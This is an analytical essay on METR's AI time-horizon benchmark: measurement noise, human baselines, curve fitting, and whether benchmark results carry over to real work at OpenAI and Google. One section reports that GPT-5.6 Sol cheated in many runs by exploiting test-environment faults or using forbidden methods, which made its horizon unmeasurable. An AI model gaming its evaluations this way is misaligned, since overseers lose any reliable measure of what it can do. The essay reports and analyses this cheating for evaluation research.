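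Even the enlarged suite was soon too easy. In a February progress report, METR (2026) notes that the tasks used to estimate the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. Unless a model fails enough tasks, METR can't tell where its success rate drops to 50%. METR estimated that 19 tasks in the suite would take people more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time. METR's David Rein warned that the measurement is "extremely noisy," and Lee reports that the 95% interval for the model's 12-hour horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours.

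With so few failures, small decisions in the analysis also have larger effects. In March 2026, METR (2026) described a mistake it had just fixed in its use of regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. A likely reason is that a penalty can make the curve too flat. If a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and there is little data on longer ones, a curve with a β of 0.6 reaches 50% at 5 hours, while a flatter curve with a β of 0.5 reaches it at 6.8 hours. Older models have plenty of results on both sides of the horizon, so the penalty moves their 50% point less.

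METR published a larger revision on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's evidence on public models' ability to speed up AI research. They add in the rest of the title that such capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Some of the new tasks require judgment, and models do worse on those than on coding.

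Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. The article cites The Information, a technology news site, for these results. They are roughly consistent with the earlier figures, since an increase from 12 hours in February to 40 hours in September would be 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one about every four months. This check is only approximate because the suite changed in between and "about a working week" is imprecise.

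The doubling time in the original chart was seven months. Newsroom America gives it as four months, which is the figure for more recent models. In a two-year forecast, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 11, and a 3.6-month one multiplies it by about 100. A 40-hour horizon would grow to about 430 hours at the slower rate and about 4,000 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work, at the faster rate.

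Past results are not enough to choose between forecasts. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth models to the Time Horizon 1.1 results. The models fit the past almost equally well but gave very different forecasts. A different measure gives some support to the recent, faster rate. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, mentions a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The index has risen by about 14 points a year, which would be 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. But agreement between two measures of the same past AI models does not show that either trend will continue.

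### GPT-5.6 Sol and cheating

All these estimates assume that testers can tell whether a run succeeded. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found cheating in a larger share of runs than for any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model gets a better result by exploiting a fault in the test environment or by using a method that the task forbids. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs:

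| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, which is 4.6 doublings. With a doubling time of four months, the choice of scoring rule makes as much difference as a year and a half of progress.

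METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, which is the most sensible of the three methods for deciding whether the model did the work. But it may underestimate ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success may overestimate ability, since finding a hole in a test is a different skill from doing the task.

Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating the horizon, which is why the interval is so wide. Its upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Leaving the runs out would also make a model look more capable than it is if it cheats mostly on tasks it can't do honestly.

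METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so rewording them might change the same model's horizon. To judge Sol's ability, METR relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of the best existing systems in software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

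### Whose time sets the scale

Errors in the human times affect every model's horizon at once. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, LessWrong, November 2026) tested how much these errors matter. METR treats each task's human time as exact, even if it comes from a few attempts or an estimate. ErnestScribbler let the human times vary within their likely range of error and recalculated the horizons and doubling times, which widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%.

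A shared bias distorts time horizons more than random error does. People take very different amounts of time to do the same task, and METR's testers might all have been unusually fast or slow. If they differed from the intended standard by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could then be about 5 hours or 28 hours.

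METR's average also leaves out people who failed. Suppose five programmers try a task. Three finish in 2, 3 and 4 hours, and the other two give up after 8. METR's method gives a human time of 3 hours, although a typical programmer would need longer. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. With a doubling time of four months, a 2.3-fold error would change the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months. ErnestScribbler had AI write nearly all the code but published it, so others can check the calculations.

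One bias could still affect the slope, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for it. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger programmers. The human times for those tasks would then be too short relative to the times for easier tasks, so recent models' horizons would be too low and METR would have underestimated the speed of progress. For example, suppose the measured horizon grows from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, which is four doublings at four months each. If an ordinary skilled programmer would need 32 hours for the "16-hour" tasks, the horizon actually doubled five times, or once every 3.2 months.

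Human completion times also depend on whose times are used. Naam points out that METR's represent a generally skilled programmer, and that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast. Measured against that expert, a 40-hour horizon could shrink to 4 hours. The longer figure is relevant to an employer who would otherwise assign the work to a capable newcomer, and the shorter one to an employer with the right expert on staff. A claim that a model can do "a week of human work" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the person's level of expertise in the field.

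The same problem arises in mathematics. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* warns that its horizons depend on the choice of human baseline, the choice of task family, and which attempts are available for each model. It treats them as summaries of one benchmark, not as fixed properties of a model.

### Whether equal steps in time are equal steps in difficulty

METR assumes that a task's difficulty for a model rises linearly with the log of human completion time, so going from 1 minute to 2 adds as much difficulty as going from 8 hours to 16. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 26 models and the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve whose slope could vary. In a second version, they also estimated each task's difficulty from how all the models had done on it, and allowed for tasks of the same type being similarly hard.

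The researchers tested the new curves on tasks not used to fit them. The 228 tasks belong to 79 families of similar tasks, and the researchers divided these families into five groups. They fitted the curves to four groups and predicted success in the fifth, then repeated this for each group. Both versions of the curve predicted better than the straight line on all 12 scoring measures. For most individual models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence comes mainly from all 26 models together.

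The curve was close to a straight line, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take people 2 minutes. A model therefore has to improve much less to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

The correction matters most for six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of their new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the most capable models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the flat stretch is not a reason to distrust the recent many-hour horizons.

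Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and visibly better than they matched the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own improved method. METR's straight line evidently ranks models and measures the distances between them well on this suite. It is less good at expressing ability in human minutes, which is what made the time horizon popular.

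This weakness is more serious for people who use the relation in reverse. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates task difficulty from models' results, then uses METR's data to convert it into human time. It applies this method to benchmarks without exact human times, including SWE-bench Verified and GDPval, which could save a great deal of human testing. But if 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for models, we can't tell from a task's difficulty which of the two it is, and a straight-line conversion will give a more precise answer than the data support.

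The November 2026 update extends the scale into a new range. Nguyen and Fithian's curve covers tasks of up to about 30 hours, and they see no reason why difficulty must keep rising at the same rate beyond that. If it levels off again, a model could go from a one-week to a one-month horizon with little real improvement. If it rises more steeply, horizons could stall while models keep improving. Standard METR-style fits would not reveal either change because they assume a straight line.

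## Whether results on timed tasks carry over to real work

A time horizon of a working week describes a model's results on METR's own tasks. To count as evidence of general ability, it must also predict how well the model does on work that METR didn't choose and that can't be scored automatically. A task suite can lack this predictive validity even if its human completion times are exact and no model cheats. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* acknowledged that models could not yet reliably handle even remote executive assistance, and that it was unclear how their rapid gains corresponded to real-world impact.

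Agreement between benchmarks can't show that their results carry over to real work. Zhu describes a study by Wan and colleagues, who wrote benchmarks for particular occupations. In most comparisons across ten models, these predicted scores on GDPval, which is itself a benchmark, at least as well as general benchmarks did.

### How scoring rules select tasks

A program can mark a task only if somebody has decided beforehand what counts as success. Suppose a manager asks an employee to deal with complaints about late deliveries. The employee has to find out whether the warehouse, the courier or the website is at fault, talk a colleague into changing something, and perhaps wait months to learn whether it helped. A benchmark designer who needs an automatic score would supply the delivery records and ask which courier is late most often. Answering that question is part of the job, but the designer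 has already worked out what to ask. Lee likewise argues that the tasks in METR's chart are well-defined and self-contained, whereas at work the goal may change halfway through and people may disagree afterwards about whether the result was good.

Quality control can also make benchmark tasks less like real work. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports removing 15 tasks from the original suite and revising 53, generally because the description was confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring had errors. Any careful tester would make these changes, but real work often comes with confusing descriptions. The choice of tasks also affects the results. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes on the old suite to 214 on the new one, a 55% increase that METR attributes mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs.

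Automatic scoring also affects training, because models learn most easily where a program can recognize success, as in chess and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and notes that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have sped up as much. The tasks that are easiest to put in a benchmark are therefore also the easiest for developers to train on, so a suite made of them overrepresents the work that models do well.

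### Messiness

METR calls what such tasks leave out "messiness". Its original paper defines messiness by 16 factors that make a task harder for AI. These include irreversible mistakes and limited resources, according to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, a blogger's summary. METR gave its longer tasks one point for each factor present. They averaged 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

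Models did worse on the messier tasks than on tidy ones of similar length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. This is the best argument for taking the trend seriously outside the suite. The evidence covers only the lower half of the messiness scale, so anyone who applies the trend to writing a research paper is assuming that it continues from 8 points to 15.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticizes METR's benchmark using METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones. A computer scores every task, no task involves working with or against other agents, few require using a scarce resource sparingly, and few penalize a single mistake. Witkin also objects that the human times come from a small and biased sample of METR's peers, and concludes that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That conclusion is too strong if the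 trend also holds on messier tasks, but he is right that the benchmark has no tasks like those that take up much of a manager's week.

Nobody has a formula for converting a time horizon on tidy tasks into one on messy tasks. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* searched METR's transcripts for properties that explain why agents are much stronger at some tasks than others, but reports a mostly null result, which its author attributes largely to the data and the method.

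### Tasks that require judgment

Newsroom America, summarizing a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of the judgment tasks in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. Both are relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. METR employees considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

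The first task is realistic because the people who judged the designs would have used them. But it needs a human comparison, since many first drafts of an evaluation may be useless whoever writes them, and a strict threshold gives a nearly usable design the same mark as nonsense. It also needs enough attempts. If models submitted 20 designs and all were useless, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. Graders should also not know which designs came from a machine, since they might judge those less charitably.

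Tests that ask a model to rate philosophical arguments have no answer key, so they usually have to compare the model's ratings with people's. A model that disagreed with the raters because it had identified a flaw they missed would lose marks. This is a bigger concern when a model performs nearly as well as people than when it does clearly worse.

Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist who had tested GPT-4 on old and new programming problems, told *MIT Technology Review* that he welcomed the move toward such evaluations and was not surprised by the models' weakness on open-ended tasks. These two results are more direct evidence against claims of human-level generality than a shorter horizon would be, because they concern tasks the other suites omit.

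### Differences between kinds of work

Time horizons differ a great deal even among tasks that a program can score. When METR applied its method to benchmarks from several fields in July 2025, horizons for software, mathematics and science questions were roughly 50 to 200 minutes. Those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, though growing at a similar rate. The models tested are long out of date, but the result shows that a model's time horizon depends on the kind of task being measured.

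METR's *Progress Report* (2026) distinguishes tasks by how easily an agent can check its own progress. Its assessment of internal systems at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. In MirrorCode, for example, an agent recreates a complex program in another language without seeing the source code, but can repeatedly compare the two programs' behavior. Agents were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of an adversary.

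The standard time horizon can understate what models do as well as overstate it. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR researcher, describes agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, projects that would take a person many weeks or months, and did better than their measured horizons suggested. Both projects are unusually well specified. For example, anyone can test a compiler by using it to compile existing programs and checking whether they work.

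The same unevenness appears within OpenAI, according to its own data. The first three rows below come from *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's November report on how agents contribute to its research. The other rows come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, which gives estimates for August to October by broader category.

| Kind of work at OpenAI | Success without human help |
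|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for running models | 25% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |

Writing code for running models is a software task, so the boundary doesn't simply separate software from other work. The rates also don't account for task length, and checking on a training run may take less time than writing that code.

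### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

METR also studied whether maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, would accept AI-written fixes that pass a benchmark's tests. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced the study, which was based on SWE-bench Verified, and METR published the results in March 2026. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed. The AI agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after criticism, so the study does not show how well they could do in a normal review.

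A stricter standard can shorten a horizon far more than it lowers a success rate. The invented model described earlier completes 70% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 16-hour tasks, for a horizon of four hours. If reviewers reject half of its successes, the rates fall to 35% and 15%, and a curve through those two points reaches 50% at about 13 minutes. Halving the success rate cuts the horizon by a factor of nearly 19 because success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a modest drop in success corresponds to many doublings of length.

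Productivity trials measure whether people finish work sooner with AI, regardless of the quality of a first attempt. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each task. They took 19% longer on tasks where they could use it. They had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards they still believed it had.

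A second trial had trouble measuring AI's effect because developers had become reluctant to work without it. METR reports that they held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, since they might have had to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 60 minutes by hand. With AI, five take 20 minutes and five take 70, so the average falls to 45 minutes, a saving of 25%. If the developer keeps the first five out of the trial, the remaining tasks take 17% longer with AI.

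Many developers also ran several agents at once. A developer who supervises agents on two tasks that would each take an hour by hand, and finishes both in 90 minutes, saves half an hour overall. But if each task is timed separately, each is recorded as taking 90 minutes instead of 60. In February 2026 METR announced that it was redesigning the study. The early slowdown therefore doesn't show how current tools affect speed, and the second trial can't provide a reliable new estimate.

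People's own estimates of their speed-up are a poor substitute. METR later spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, where employees in informal polls estimated that the latest model made them up to twelve times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. METR itself estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, within a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It cautioned that the index behind this estimate covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate real improvement.

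### Naam's comparison with work inside OpenAI and Google

The most direct challenge to benchmark horizons is Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), which uses figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own agents. At an 80% success rate, Naam puts the horizon for real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Naam argues that the gap is widening and that influential forecasts of very rapid progress are based on the wrong curve.

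Those multiples imply benchmark horizons of about 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI. Naam derived both from Epoch Capabilities Index scores, and METR measured neither. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he reproduces is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Using that horizon, the gaps would be 27-fold for Google and 15-fold for OpenAI, but this probably understates them, since the agents at work in October were newer.

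The human times also differ, since METR's are for generally skilled programmers. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's code and works ten times as fast, adjusting for that would reduce 33 to about 3. Naam mentions this difference and correctly replies that the gaps exceed tenfold, but what remains after the adjustment is small enough for other differences to matter. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and estimated the times for the rest.

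The two settings also define success differently. A model with a 9-hour horizon at 80% and a curve as steep as Claude Opus 4.5's should complete about 89% of tasks that take people two to four hours. OpenAI's agents completed 46%, about half the expected rate, and maintainers' rejection of half the passing code would by itself produce a drop of that size. Stricter standards could therefore explain the 33-fold gap in task length without a 33-fold deficit in ability, though this doesn't prove that they are the cause. TechRadar notes that work at OpenAI that looks finished can still contain mistakes that need substantial human correction.

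OpenAI counts what agents complete on their own, and METR's agents also work alone. But METR's staff have written and tested each task description beforehand, so its agents start with human help that a researcher's hurried request may not provide. Leaving out this help is reasonable when testing whether a model can follow a good specification, but an employer who would have to write the specification needs to count it.

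Task selection could bias the company data in either direction. Researchers may keep back work they expect agents to fail, which makes agents look better than they would on the whole job. They may also hand over harder work as agents improve, which hides progress. A change in the mix of tasks can also shift the average even if the agents stay the same. Using the rates in OpenAI's report, the average would be 52% if half of the agents' assignments were monitoring training runs and half were writing code for running models, but 38.5% if a quarter were monitoring and three quarters were writing code.

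### Lower horizons that are still rising

The usual reply to Naam is that the horizon on real work can be much shorter than on a benchmark and still grow quickly. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if both horizons doubled every four months, the one on real work would trail the benchmark by about 20 months. Naam concedes that exponential growth quickly overcomes even a hundredfold gap. His argument depends on his claim that the horizon on real work is growing much more slowly.

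OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The horizons in the last two rows below come from drawing the kind of curve METR uses through each month's two success rates. The rates are placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
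| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, but the 80% horizon is on course to double in about 19 months. The two rates differ because the odds of success rose more on the longer tasks, which flattens the curve. Naam thus finds slow growth partly because he chose 80%, which is well outside the range of these data. Impossible requests distort the result further. If 15% of all tasks were impossible, agents would need to complete 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. Leaving out the impossible ones would double October's 80% horizon to about 33 minutes. Naam did adjust for such tasks, and says that uncertainty about their number hardly affects his conclusions.

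The 50% figures are still consistent with his claim, however. A horizon that doubles every five months falls further and further behind one that doubles every 3.6 months, the recent rate on METR's benchmark, and the ratio between them would nearly double each year. The data cover seven months, with two success rates per month, so a change in the mix of tasks could easily produce the difference between those growth rates.

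Researchers at OpenAI evidently find the agents valuable despite their failures. When surveyed about what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, they gave a median answer of 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. But that value may depend on people catching the agents' mistakes and choosing what they work on next, and OpenAI says that people are still central to the work.
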